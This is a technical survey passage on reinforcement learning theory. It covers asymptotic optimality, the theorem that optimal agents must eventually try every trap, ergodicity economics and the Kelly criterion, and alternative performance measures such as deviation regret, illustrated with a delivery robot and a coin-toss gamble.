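Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal because it commits to each test. In an example by Leike and colleagues, a possible reward lies behind two steps that give no reward, and the agent has to keep checking whether the path has opened. After the first step, the best choice is to turn back, but the agent takes the second step as well. This happens infinitely often, and each time the agent's value is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the optimum, or 0.045 at γ = 0.9.

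### A strongly optimal agent

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, that avoids such commitments. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length. At each step, it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition with probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Otherwise it takes the action it expects to lead to the most reward. Because it decides again at every step, it can abandon an expedition at any point. It completes a particular three-step expedition with probability at most (1/36)³, or about 1 in 47,000.

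The total information Inq can expect to gain under its prior is finite, so the expected gain from every expedition tends to 0, and so does the probability of exploring. As this happens, Inq's predictions for any course of action become accurate over any fixed number of steps. If its horizon is bounded, a fixed number of steps covers nearly all of the discount weight, so its value approaches the best available with probability 1. This holds in every computable environment, including random ones.

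The theorem doesn't contradict the 2011 impossibility result, which applies only to deterministic policies. A deterministic agent either goes down for 29 steps or does not, and a strongly optimal one must stop doing so at some definite time. A randomised agent could go down at step t with probability t^(−1/29), independently each time. This probability tends to 0, and so does the expected loss. But the chance of going down 29 times in a row shrinks only about as fast as 1/t, so such runs occur infinitely often, and the agent eventually discovers any reward they unlock. The probability of going down declines very slowly, though, and falls below 1% only after 10^58 steps.

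The bounded horizon matters too. Of the three discounts in the table, only geometric discounting has one. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal for all computable environments, because the horizon may grow faster than the agent can learn about distant consequences.

Inq is not computable, so Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation that plans six steps ahead. In simulated grids with one cell that gave a reward 75% of the time, the approximation did about as well as BayesExp. It matched Thompson sampling on a 10 × 10 grid and outperformed it on a 20 × 20 grid.

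*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves only that its agent's gap from optimal performance eventually stays below a chosen ε. The agent, AIQI, predicts the future reward of each action without a model of the environment, and it takes random actions at a small constant rate. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the proof uses a rate of at most one step in 10,000.

In the A → B example, where A earns 1 and B is a trap, an agent with that rate takes the fatal action "go" by chance with probability 0.00005 per step, so it survives for 20,000 steps on average. Until it enters B, its discounted value is 0.995, which is 0.005 below the best, and afterwards the gap is 0. The agent therefore satisfies the guarantee on every step, even though it eventually enters B and earns nothing from then on.

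### When the guarantee carries over to average reward

If mistakes are reversible, asymptotic optimality also leads to a high average reward. Leike and colleagues prove that a policy's regret over T steps grows more slowly than T if the policy is asymptotically optimal in mean, the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and never rise, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The proof uses Hutter's argument for getting from discounted value to average value.

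"Recoverable" has a different meaning here than in Ryabko and Hutter's work. The expected best value still available at step t may depend on whether the agent has behaved well or badly until then, but the difference must tend to 0 as t grows. This condition is demanding under geometric discounting. In the stay-or-go example, an agent in B needs one step to return to A, which lowers its value by 0.01 at γ = 0.99 however large t is, so the condition fails even though the MDP is ergodic. With a growing horizon, this loss tends to 0.

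The weights e^(−√k)/√k are a useful compromise. Their horizon grows, so every weakly communicating finite POMDP is recoverable, but it grows slowly enough for exploration to become a negligible share of the agent's life. The horizon of quadratic weights grows too fast for this, so an agent might infinitely often spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment and maximizes discounted value can have regret proportional to T. For example, the delivery robot at γ = 0.99 takes the direct route until the crowd destroys it.

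### Why an optimal agent tries everything

Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, because any trap might hide a large reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a formal version of this warning for agents that are asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones.

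The theorem applies to any event, such as the agent's destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and, each time it does, following a certain computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above a fixed ε > 0. For the delivery robot, the situation is the start of a trip, the policy is to take the direct route for 10 steps, and ε can be any number below 0.01.

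The theorem also requires a "No Heaven" assumption: the agent's value in the true environment must eventually stay below the maximum of 1 by some fixed margin. The agent can still receive rewards of 1, even infinitely many, as long as they don't fill nearly all of its horizon. The robot satisfies the assumption if we scale its rewards to lie between 0 and 1, because it receives no reward on most steps. The A → B example violates the assumption because A gives the maximum reward forever, but would satisfy it if A gave 0.9.

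Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens to a strongly optimal agent or at some point becomes inaccessible for good.

To see why, suppose the robot discounts at γ = 0.9999, so that the safe route has the higher value, and takes the direct route only five times in an endless life. Now suppose a second environment is identical until the robot takes the direct route a sixth time, after which it gives the maximum reward on every step. The robot's history fits both environments equally well. In the second, the robot could reach a value of about 0.999 at the start of any later trip by going direct once more. It never does, so its actual value stays far lower and it is not strongly optimal there. Since the second environment is computable, this contradicts the assumption that the robot is strongly optimal in all computable environments.

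The same argument applies to any other number of direct trips, so the robot must take the direct route infinitely often. It can never learn that it should stop, because however many direct trips have failed, the next one might still lead to paradise. With a 1% risk each time, the crowd eventually destroys the robot with probability 1, unless the direct route closes or becomes safe first.

For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version, in which the agent has to spend a positive share of its time in the dangerous situation. They add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything in this way even if the No Heaven assumption fails.

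### How much the theorem establishes

The theorem does not specify how long the agent will last, and an agent that is certain to be destroyed eventually can still survive for a very long time. Suppose the robot takes the direct route on trip t with probability 1/t and otherwise takes the safe route, which carries no risk. It has about an 87% chance of surviving its first million trips, and its chance of survival falls to one half only after about 10^30 trips. A real agent might not last nearly as long, because it would face many dangers and have many things to try.

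The term "incapacitated" is also broader than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues use it for an agent whose destruction has become inaccessible. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no way to destroy itself must have lost much of its normal capacity, although they admit that this isn't true of a chess program. But the definition also fits a robot whose owner fences off the crowd, or one whose risk per trip on the direct route tends to 0 over time. Neither robot has lost anything that matters for its deliveries. The theorem therefore allows some harmless outcomes, but it doesn't establish how likely they are.

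Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined because the proof works for any event. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. An agent that first copied itself to another machine might meet either definition and still survive, on some views of identity.

The No Heaven assumption is fairly mild, because few realistic agents would receive nearly the maximum reward forever. The requirement of optimality in every computable environment is much stronger. The proof depends on environments in which an action that has always been useless or harmful suddenly leads to permanently high reward. An agent that could rule these out in advance could learn the risk of the direct route and then avoid it. The theorem is therefore a reason to give up asymptotic optimality over such a broad class, but it doesn't show that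 every agent that learns in a dangerous world will be destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues similarly consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. But this protects AIXI only to the extent that its prior is sensible. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) points out that the prior determines whether AIXI avoids traps or steers into them.

Most later work accepts the theorem and requires less of the agent. Cohen and colleagues themselves propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to match the mentor's performance. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* adds a second concern, that a nearly optimal agent would pursue a reward that doesn't fully capture what its designers want. Its agent is a pessimistic version of AIXI that never starts exploring by itself. It hands control to a mentor at random times and whenever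 it loses confidence that it can earn rewards near the top of the range. If the mentors are safe, the agent avoids the actions they would avoid.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) also relies on a mentor. Its agent has no prior knowledge, never gets a reset and never observes its payoffs.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent without a mentor that can either abstain for a guaranteed reward of 0 or commit to an action that earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent abstains when a situation looks too unfamiliar. This can work if it often meets situations close to ones it already knows. If every situation is far from anything familiar, Plaut proves that the agent has no safe way to learn where committing beats abstaining, and that its regret cannot grow more slowly than T.

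## Should an agent be judged by the mean over many runs or by its one lifetime?

When rewards are random, average reward and discounted value are both expected values, so each averages over many imagined runs of the same policy. A deployed agent gets only one run. Baumann and colleagues therefore argue that maximising either measure doesn't serve the individual agent if the mean over runs differs from what a single endless run brings.

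### When a single run is representative

Reward ergodicity in the strong sense is rare because it requires the expected reward at every step, including the first, to equal the time average of almost every run. Even the machine that breaks down and gets repaired meets this condition only if we draw its starting state from the stationary distribution.

Asymptotic reward ergodicity only requires the expected reward to approach the time average as the run goes on. Baumann and colleagues prove that this holds for any finite Markov chain that is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, provided that rewards depend only on the transitions.

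Ergodic rewards don't show that a policy is good. A delivery robot that always goes through the crowd meets the weaker, asymptotic form of ergodicity because the wreck is its only recurrent class, so its expected reward and the time average of every run both tend to 0. By Baumann and colleagues' own theorem, a single absorbing state breaks only the strong form, although they list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity. The safe route fails even the asymptotic form if the robot receives its 80 points on every twentieth step, because the expected reward then never converges.

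They give other examples of broken ergodicity. A reward may depend on earlier rewards, as when wealth or a population of cells multiplies. The environment's rules may change over time, or seem to change because other agents in it are learning. The state space may consist of separate parts, with the agent starting in one of them at random. The state may also drift without end, as with a robot meant to travel as far as possible, but the rewards can still be ergodic. If the robot's reward for each step is the distance it gains, and it walks at a steady pace, every step brings the same reward, although its position never settles.

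An earlier paper, *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), contains a clearer mistake. It describes an agent that gets +1 or −1 with equal probability at each step, and calls these rewards non-ergodic because the variance of their total grows without bound. But the total typically grows only like √T, so the average over T steps tends to 0, the expected reward. The 2026 theorem classes the same rewards as ergodic.

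### A game that grows on average

A better example is the coin toss from Ole Peters, the leading figure in "ergodicity economics", a research programme that evaluates gambles by how wealth grows over time. A player starts with 100 and stakes some share F of their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake, and tails takes away 40%.

Suppose the player stakes everything each time. Expected wealth grows by 5% per round. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one is above the starting 100. Over a long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a typical run, wealth is therefore multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round.

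After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 13,150 and median wealth about 0.52. More than half of that mean comes from the roughly one run in 62,000 with at least 71 heads. After 1,000 rounds, about one player in 7,000 has more than they started with.

For any share F, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F².

This is largest at F = 0.25, where it equals 1.0125, which gives long-run growth of about 0.6% per round.

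| Share staked | Mean growth per round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 12.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 10,600 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 49,800 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 100 |
| 100% | 5% | −5.1% | about 10^(−21) |

Mean growth increases with the share staked, F, up to F = 1, so an agent that maximises expected wealth stakes everything. Staking the share that maximises typical growth is known as the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

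### Does average reward have the same flaw?

Baumann and colleagues conclude that an agent maximizing average reward would also stake everything, because average reward is calculated by taking the expected value before letting time go to infinity. Sheng and Baumann (2025) make the same criticism in *Beyond expected value*. Whether the order of these two steps matters depends on the rewards.

If all rewards lie within fixed bounds and the running average converges in almost every run, it makes no difference whether the expectation or the limit is taken first. The limit of the expected averages equals the expected value of the limits, by the bounded convergence theorem. In a finite MDP, both conditions hold for every stationary policy. They therefore hold for the delivery robot, and average reward correctly ranks its safe route higher. Baumann and colleagues open their article with this robot,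 but the example supports their objection only when it is applied to finite-horizon or strongly discounted totals.

In the coin toss, the rewards are changes in wealth, and they have no upper bound. If the player stakes everything, the expected average over m rounds is

100(1.05^m − 1)/m,

which is about 130 after 100 rounds and grows without limit. In almost every run, the player loses nearly the whole 100, and the average tends to 0. Here the two limits can't change places.

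Staking everything maximizes the expected average reward over any fixed number of rounds. Over an endless run, however, the expected average is infinite for every positive stake, so average reward doesn't distinguish a stake of 1% from one of 100%. Discounting doesn't solve the problem either. At γ = 0.9, the expected discounted sum is highest when the player stakes everything, and at γ = 0.99 it is infinite for every stake above about 20%.

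Looking at a single run removes only part of the difficulty. The time average of the changes in wealth is 0 if the player stakes more than half, but it is infinite for every stake between 0 and half, because wealth then grows exponentially. To single out 25%, we have to measure something else, namely the growth rate of wealth, which is the time average of

ln(R_t / R_(t−1)),

where R_t is the wealth after round t. This quantity always lies between ln 0.6 and ln 1.5. If we make it the reward, the two limits agree again, and an ordinary average-reward agent will stake a quarter of its wealth. The coin toss is therefore an argument about what to count as reward more than an argument against average reward.

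A cap on wealth also removes the worst behaviour. Suppose the reward in each round is the player's current wealth, which can't exceed one million. Staking everything forever now has an average reward of 0. Staking a quarter of current wealth each round until it reaches a million, then stopping, averages a million. But so does staking 1% until then, which takes far longer, because a finite delay still doesn't affect average reward.

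### When the long-run average depends on luck

Bounded rewards make the expected average meaningful, but it can still differ from the average of every individual run. The earlier gamble between a region that earns 1 per step and one that earns 0 has an expected average reward of 0.3, while each run's long-run average is either 1 or 0. By this measure, the gamble scores higher than a safe alternative that earns 0.25 on every step, even though 70% of agents that take it would earn nothing for the rest of their lives.

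We can't settle this by looking at one lifetime instead, because the agent doesn't know before it moves which lifetime it will get. The robot that may work in a small town or a big city can adapt its policy if it finds out early enough where it is. But in the gamble, the agent can't find out the outcome before it moves, because chance decides it only afterwards.

Ranking the two options therefore requires weighing the lucky runs against the unlucky ones. The mean gives every run equal weight, which is one possible attitude to risk. In a finite MDP with a single recurrent class under every policy, all runs of a given policy end with the same average, so no such attitude is necessary.

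### Changing the reward

Existing algorithms maximise expected values, so Baumann and colleagues (2023) keep the algorithm and transform the accumulated return, R. They look for a function h such that h(R) grows by a constant amount per step plus random noise with the same spread at every step. The expected change in h(R) per step then equals its long-run average in a single run. For the coin toss, h is the logarithm.

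An agent in an unknown environment has to estimate h from data. The method records one run, plots the squared change in return against the current return, and fits a smooth curve v(R) to the result. It then sets

h(R) = ∫ dR / √v(R),

which compresses the scale where changes are large. In the coin toss, the typical change is proportional to R, so √v(R) is too, and the integral gives the logarithm.

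To test this, the researchers trained agents to choose a stake in each round, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common deep reinforcement learning algorithm. After 100,000 training episodes, each policy played 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, starting each run with 100.

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
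| Change in the learned h | about 17,500 | about 957,000 |

The untransformed agent also has the lowest mean, even though it was supposed to maximise the mean, because a hundred runs are too few to include the rare ones that end with very large wealth. When Baumann and colleagues ran its policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000, above the 15,883 of the agent trained on log wealth. The transformed agents did much better than the untransformed agent in a typical run, but neither came close to the median of 49,800 achieved by always betting a quarter of one's wealth. In some training runs, agents with transformed rewards got stuck on a policy of never betting.

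The same thing happened whenever the researchers used an exponential transformation set to penalise risk. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning often uses such transformations, but they suit returns that grow logarithmically, and wealth in the coin toss grows or shrinks exponentially.

Two further tests used REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates its policy after complete runs, on standard simulated control tasks. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers doubled the length of the pole and of the episode after training, and the transformation helped slightly. In Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, they lengthened one link from 1 to 1.5. The agent with transformed returns still managed the task, while the ordinary agent scored close to the minimum. These averages over five runs suggest that agents with transformed returns cope better with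 changes to the machine, but they aren't evidence that the agents avoid permanent loss.

No function h of the return alone can solve the delivery robot's problem. Once the crowd has destroyed the robot, its total never changes, so h of that total never changes either. A working robot with the same total keeps earning, so the noise can't be the same in both cases. In 2026, Baumann and colleagues acknowledged that in complex environments the transformation should probably depend on the agent's state and actions.

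The training procedure also requires more than one lifetime. To learn h for the coin toss, the agent first records a run in which it stakes everything, and then practises for 100,000 episodes. An agent with only one lifetime would lose it in the first run, before it could practise.

### Estimating growth directly

Sheng and Baumann don't look for a transformation. Their agent maximises

(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × growth rate,

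where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. When returns multiply, the growth rate follows from the geometric mean of the growth factors. In the coin toss, for example, the geometric mean of 1.5 and 0.6 is 0.949. For other environments, they estimate growth by adding up the rewards in a window of N steps and taking the Nth root of the total, with its sign kept.

This estimate probably no longer measures growth. If the player stakes everything and tosses two heads, wealth rises from 100 to 225, by a factor of 1.5 per round. The rewards of 50 and 75 add up to 125, and the square root of 125 is 11.2. For a player who starts with 10,000, the estimate would be ten times as large, although wealth grows at the same rate. The square root gives less weight to very large gains and losses.

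Sheng and Baumann compared their method with ordinary multi-step Q-learning, which corresponds to λ = 0. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, every positive λ they tried beat the ordinary method with N = 2. In Cart-Pole, with N = 5, most values did. The method also learned a winning strategy for the coin toss at λ = 1. But its theory assumes an irreducible chain, which excludes any environment with a trap. The algorithm also handles only a finite set of actions so far.

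### Training on repeated choices

A third approach keeps the reward and the objective unchanged. In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) let the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that its wealth compounds.

In their main test, a safe action multiplies wealth by a fixed factor s. A risky action multiplies it by a low factor r₁ with probability p and by a high factor r₂ otherwise. The researchers train separate agents at different values of p and find the value at which agents switch from the risky action to the safe one. Theory predicts the switch at

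p_E = (r₂ − s)/(r₂ − r₁) for agents that maximise expected wealth, and

p_T = (ln r₂ − ln s)/(ln r₂ − ln r₁) for agents that maximise growth.

With the numbers from the coin toss and a safe action that leaves wealth unchanged, p_E is 0.556 and p_T is 0.443. The two kinds of agent disagree when the chance of losing is between these values, and a fair coin's chance of 0.5 is almost exactly in the middle.

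Earlier work by the same group used small problems in which the agent keeps a table of values. Agents trained on single choices switched at p_E, while those trained on repeated choices switched near p_T. The 2026 study replaces the table with a neural network that takes the agent's current wealth as input, and it includes an investment task in which the agent chooses what share of its wealth to risk. Verbruggen and colleagues report that training over time can correct the preference for expected wealth, but a more powerful network doesn't. In the coin toss, too, agents trained this way did better than agents trained on single steps.

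Repetition helps even though it doesn't change which action maximises expected wealth. The expected wealth after M rounds is the expected growth factor raised to the power M, so an agent that could calculate expected values exactly would still switch at p_E. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate what an agent experiences in training if the episodes are long enough. The agent hardly ever sees the runs that make the expected value so large, so it underestimates that value, and this error happens to favour growth.

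If so, whether the repetition helps depends on how much the agent trains. Baumann and colleagues give the opposite explanation for the failure of their untransformed PPO agent. They say it came across a few enormous returns in its 100,000 episodes and learned to value risky stakes because of them. More training data could therefore undo the benefit of the repetition. Longer episodes would make the enormous returns rarer but also larger.

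### Is this just logarithmic utility?

Maximising the growth rate in the coin toss is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Economists know this as expected utility with a logarithmic utility function, an idea from Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, an early work in ergodicity economics, accepts that the two are mathematically equivalent but derives the logarithm from growth over time. Bernoulli had justified the logarithm by how people behave, and he also accepted Gabriel Cramer's square-root utility, which has no such connection with growth.

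The choice of function makes a large difference to the stake:

| Utility of wealth w | Best share to stake | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| w | 100% | −5.1% |
| √w | 50% | 0% |
| ln w | 25% | 0.6% |
| −1/w | 12.5% | 0.5% |

A player with square-root utility stakes exactly the share of their wealth at which it typically stops growing. For all four utility functions, the best share to stake is the same whether the game lasts one round or a million.

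In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted in 2011), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that when the horizon is long, people are tempted to believe, wrongly, that maximising the geometric mean comes close to maximising expected utility in general. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he conceded that a player who maximises growth would almost certainly beat him over a long enough horizon, but he still kept to his own tastes for risk.

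The coin toss shows how both statements can be true. After 100 rounds, there is about a 96% chance that a player who stakes a quarter of their wealth each round is ahead of one who stakes everything. But mean wealth is 346 for the cautious player and 13,150 for the one who stakes everything. As the game gets longer, the player who stakes everything comes out ahead less often but by larger amounts, and someone who values each unit of money equally will still prefer to be that player.

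Cautious people can reject the growth-optimal (Kelly) stake because it is too risky for them. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes 1,000 simulated investors who each started with 1,000 and made 700 bets with an expected profit of 14%. When they followed the Kelly criterion, their median final wealth was 17,269, but 130 of them failed to finish above their starting wealth, and one had 18 left. With half the stakes, the median was 8,043, the lowest result was 145, and 46 failed to finish ahead. Ziemba accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct but doesn't think they make the strategy less useful in practice.

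Ziemba also cites Harry Markowitz, who defended the phrase "better in the long run" because, with probability 1, the growth maximiser eventually gets ahead of a given rival and stays ahead forever. Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life isn't therefore obliged to follow the strategy. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* found that the wait can be long for risky investments. In the coin toss, a player who stakes 25% needs about 3,500 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 12.5%.

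The dispute flared up again over ergodicity economics. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compared it with standard theory for an investor who divides money between a safe asset and a risky one. If the risky asset has an expected return μ and a volatility σ, and the safe one returns r, expected utility theory recommends putting the share

(μ − r)/(aσ²)

into the risky asset, where a measures the investor's aversion to risk. Maximising growth gives the same formula with a = 1. Toda then asks what growth maximisation would recommend to someone who also has to decide how much to spend in youth, middle age and retirement, and he finds no answer. His charge that the theory makes no testable predictions goes too far, because he himself describes the investment formula as one that data could test.

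In the same year, Ford and Kay's *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* described ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximisation with a "new metaphysical justification". They argued that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can do without psychology. Eleven researchers, including Peters and Baumann, answered in a *Reply* in the same journal, *Econ Journal Watch*. They wrote that the theory's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory in experiments, and that Ford and Kay had wrongly assumed it applies only where hardly any uncertainty remains. Ford and Kay's *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* said that their criticism remained unanswered.

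Experiments have tested whether people's preferences change when the rules of growth change. If gains and losses are fixed amounts instead of percentages, wealth grows fastest for a player who maximises expected money, so a growth maximiser should behave as if utility were linear. Someone with a fixed utility function of wealth shouldn't change preferences when the rules change. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that its subjects did, from roughly logarithmic to roughly linear. This is evidence against the view that growth maximisation is only logarithmic utility under another name. It doesn't settle Samuelson's question of whether anyone has to maximise growth, because it only describes how some people choose.

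Baumann and colleagues argued in 2023 that the growth approach suits machines better because it doesn't rely on psychology, which a machine lacks. But a machine has an owner, who cares about some outcomes more than others. If many agents share their winnings, the owner has good reason to care about the mean. Suppose three players each stake everything on a separate coin and divide their total wealth equally after each round. Their wealth then typically grows by 1.6% per round, more than twice the best rate a single player can achieve with any stake, although each would almost certainly be ruined by staking everything alone.

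## Which performance measures do without ergodicity?

In environments L and R, going left or right on the first step fixes all later rewards. An agent that goes right in L earns nothing forever and can't correct its mistake, so a good performance measure should give it a low score however long it runs. Asymptotic optimality doesn't give it one, because it compares the agent only with the best that is still possible. Researchers have proposed three other kinds of measure that don't assume ergodicity. One compares the agent with altered versions of itself, another averages its value from the first step over many possible environments, and the third compares it with a mentor.

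### Regret in the worlds the agent reaches

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual foundations of reinforcement learning don't suit agents that never stop learning. Such an agent can't reset its environment or return to an earlier situation, so nobody can estimate its expected total reward by restarting it from the same point. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), who expanded the argument in a longer paper with the same title, add that average reward doesn't solve the problem. If the environment has regions from which the agent can't return, a high average may only show that it ended up in a good one by luck.

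Both papers replace the MDP with a history process, in which the next observation may depend on the whole history, as in Hutter's work on Bayes mixtures. After any history, the rest of the process is itself a history process, which Bowling and Elelimy call a world. An agent therefore enters a new world at every step, and its actions help determine which one. Bowling and Elelimy want to judge the agent by how well it adapts to these worlds.

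The agent has a learning rule σ, which chooses a policy after each history. A deviation φ is a fixed way of changing those policies, such as "take the other action in this one state" or "ignore the learning rule and always use policy π". The deviation regret over T steps is

ρ_T(φ) = (1/T) Σ (D_t − G_t), where t runs from 1 to T,

G_t = E[Σ γ^(i−t) r_i | σ, h_(t−1)] and D_t = E[Σ γ^(i−t) r_i | φ(σ), h_(t−1)], where i runs from t to t + H − 1.

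G_t is the agent's expected discounted reward over the next H steps, given its history h_(t−1) before step t. D_t is the expected discounted reward from the same history if the agent applied the deviation from then on. Discounting restarts at every step, so situations the agent reaches late count as much as those it reaches early. Bowling and Elelimy call the agent hindsight rational with respect to a set of deviations if none of them leaves a positive regret in the limit.

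Elelimy and colleagues tried the measure on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, modified so that it never resets. They trained ten agents with PPO for 50 million steps. All of them learned at first, but none was still learning successfully after about 20 million steps. The researchers used copies of each agent's network saved during training as the deviations. After an agent failed, the best of its saved networks would almost always have earned more from the same point. A falling average reward would also have revealed the failure, but it wouldn't have shown that the agent could still have done better.

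### Objections to deviation regret

One objection is that nobody observes what the deviation would have earned. Elelimy and colleagues reply that it can be estimated, because an agent that acts partly at random sometimes takes the actions the deviation would have taken, and those occasions can be weighted to stand in for the missing observations. They prove that the resulting estimate of regret converges to the true regret in a single run if the agent takes every action with at least some fixed probability c on every step.

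However, the weights can be as large as c^(−H), which is ten billion for c = 0.1 and a horizon of ten steps. The condition is also dangerous, because the randomness that makes the regret measurable will eventually make the agent enter any trap that stays within reach.

Deviation regret ignores that an agent following the deviation from the start would also have reached different situations. Elelimy and colleagues defend this choice with a two-state example. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the better state and 1 in the worse one, switching gives −10, and γ is 1/2. Without the factor 1 − γ, staying forever is worth 4 in the better state and 2 in the worse one. An agent in the worse state should stay there, because switching back is worth only −10 + 4/2 = −8. They see no point in blaming the agent forever for having left the better state. If γ were above 11/12, switching back would be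 worth more than staying, and an agent that stayed would have positive regret.

Both papers acknowledge that deviation regret does not order agents. Two agents usually reach different worlds, so lower regret doesn't show that an agent is better. They suggest that a partial order may be possible, and accept that leaderboards may still need expected discounted reward, though Elelimy and colleagues argue that this measure also has a weakness. Suppose an agent's first action decides whether it will forever play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or Go against a strong opponent. An agent that picks the easy game by default will outscore an excellent learner that picks Go, although neither knew what it was choosing.

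The last objection is that an agent could keep its regret low by going somewhere with nothing to learn. Elelimy and colleagues answer that the horizon H can grow slowly over time. This works if the agent has a way out. In the stay-or-go example, an agent that sits in B has no regret at H = 1, because leaving earns nothing on the first step. It does have regret at H = 2, because leaving leads to a reward of 1 on the second step. If B has no exit, the agent has no regret at any horizon. Elelimy and colleagues say that such an agent is doing the best it can in the world it has reached.

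### The regret of a wreck

Suppose the delivery robot always goes through the crowd, and we compare this with the deviation "always take the safe route" at γ = 0.9999. While the robot works, the safe route has a normalised value of about 4.00 points per step and the crowd route 0.81, so the robot's regret is about 3.2 per step. The crowd destroys the robot after 1,000 steps on average. From then on it earns nothing under any policy, so every later term in the sum is 0. Averaged over a million steps, its expected regret is only about 0.003 per step.

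Suppose a second robot always takes the safe route but pauses for one step on each trip. It earns 79 points every 21 steps, or 3.76 per step, and its regret for not dropping the pause stays near 0.24. The wrecked robot therefore has much lower regret than the one still making deliveries. Adding up the regret instead of averaging it doesn't help, because the wrecked robot's total stops at about 3,200 and the slow robot's total passes that after about 13,000 steps.

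Deviation regret fails the test with L and R for the same reason. An agent that goes right in L has a normalised regret of 1 on the first step and 0 on every later step, so its average over T steps is 1/T. Plaut and colleagues say that using a comparison like this is one way of assuming that every error is recoverable, because such comparisons don't measure whether another policy would have led to better states.

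*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) nevertheless recommends deviation regret for deployed agents. It points out that average reward needs an at least weakly communicating environment, and that irreversible failures and shutdowns violate this condition in many real systems. That is a good reason to distrust average reward, but deviation regret stops counting the same failures soon after they happen.

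Their main argument, that a deployed agent should keep learning while it still receives rewards, supports the measure better. In one of their experiments, an agent has to hold up a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. Policies frozen at earlier points in the run fail because they never learned to apply enough torque, while an agent that keeps learning can still hold the pendulum up. Deviation regret would detect this failure, since stronger torque would still help. In most of their successful real-world cases, mistakes also do little harm. At Lyft, an algorithm that continually learned how to match drivers with riders brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue, and a bad match affects only one ride. Even so, Lyft tested the algorithm's safety in separate experiments before using it worldwide.

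### Value from the first step under a prior

To count a permanent mistake in full, we can measure discounted value from the first step, before the agent has had a chance to make one. Going left in L then has a value of 1 and going right has a value of 0. If we score agents only in L, though, we favour those that happen to guess left, which is what Elelimy and colleagues complained about in the example with the two games. The usual remedy is to average over possible environments:

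W(π) = Σ w(ν) V_ν(π).

V_ν(π) is the value of policy π from the first step of environment ν, and the weights w(ν) form a prior. With the earlier weights of 0.6 for L and 0.4 for R, going left scores 0.6 and going right scores 0.4. Each policy has one score, so the measure ranks all agents without any assumption about ergodicity or observability.

The standard example of a performance measure that does without ergodicity is universal intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It covers all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so it needs no discount factor. Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so simpler environments count for more.

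The weights decide how much a trap matters. Suppose we don't know whether the crowd is harmless or destroys the delivery robot on 1% of trips, and we give the harmless case a probability of u. At γ = 0.9999, always going direct has a value of 9.00 if the crowd is harmless and 0.81 if it isn't, while the safe route is worth 4.00 in both cases. Going direct has the higher score if

9.00u + 0.81(1 − u) > 4.00,

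which means that u is above 0.39. The robot can't improve on this by trying the crowd a few times first. Each trip that it survives makes the harmless case more probable, so if the first direct trip is worth the risk, all later ones are too.

Two designers who put u at 0.35 and 0.45 will therefore rank the two routes differently, even if both calculate correctly. The ranking also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, going direct has the higher value even if the crowd is certain to be dangerous, so no prior over these two cases favours the safe route.

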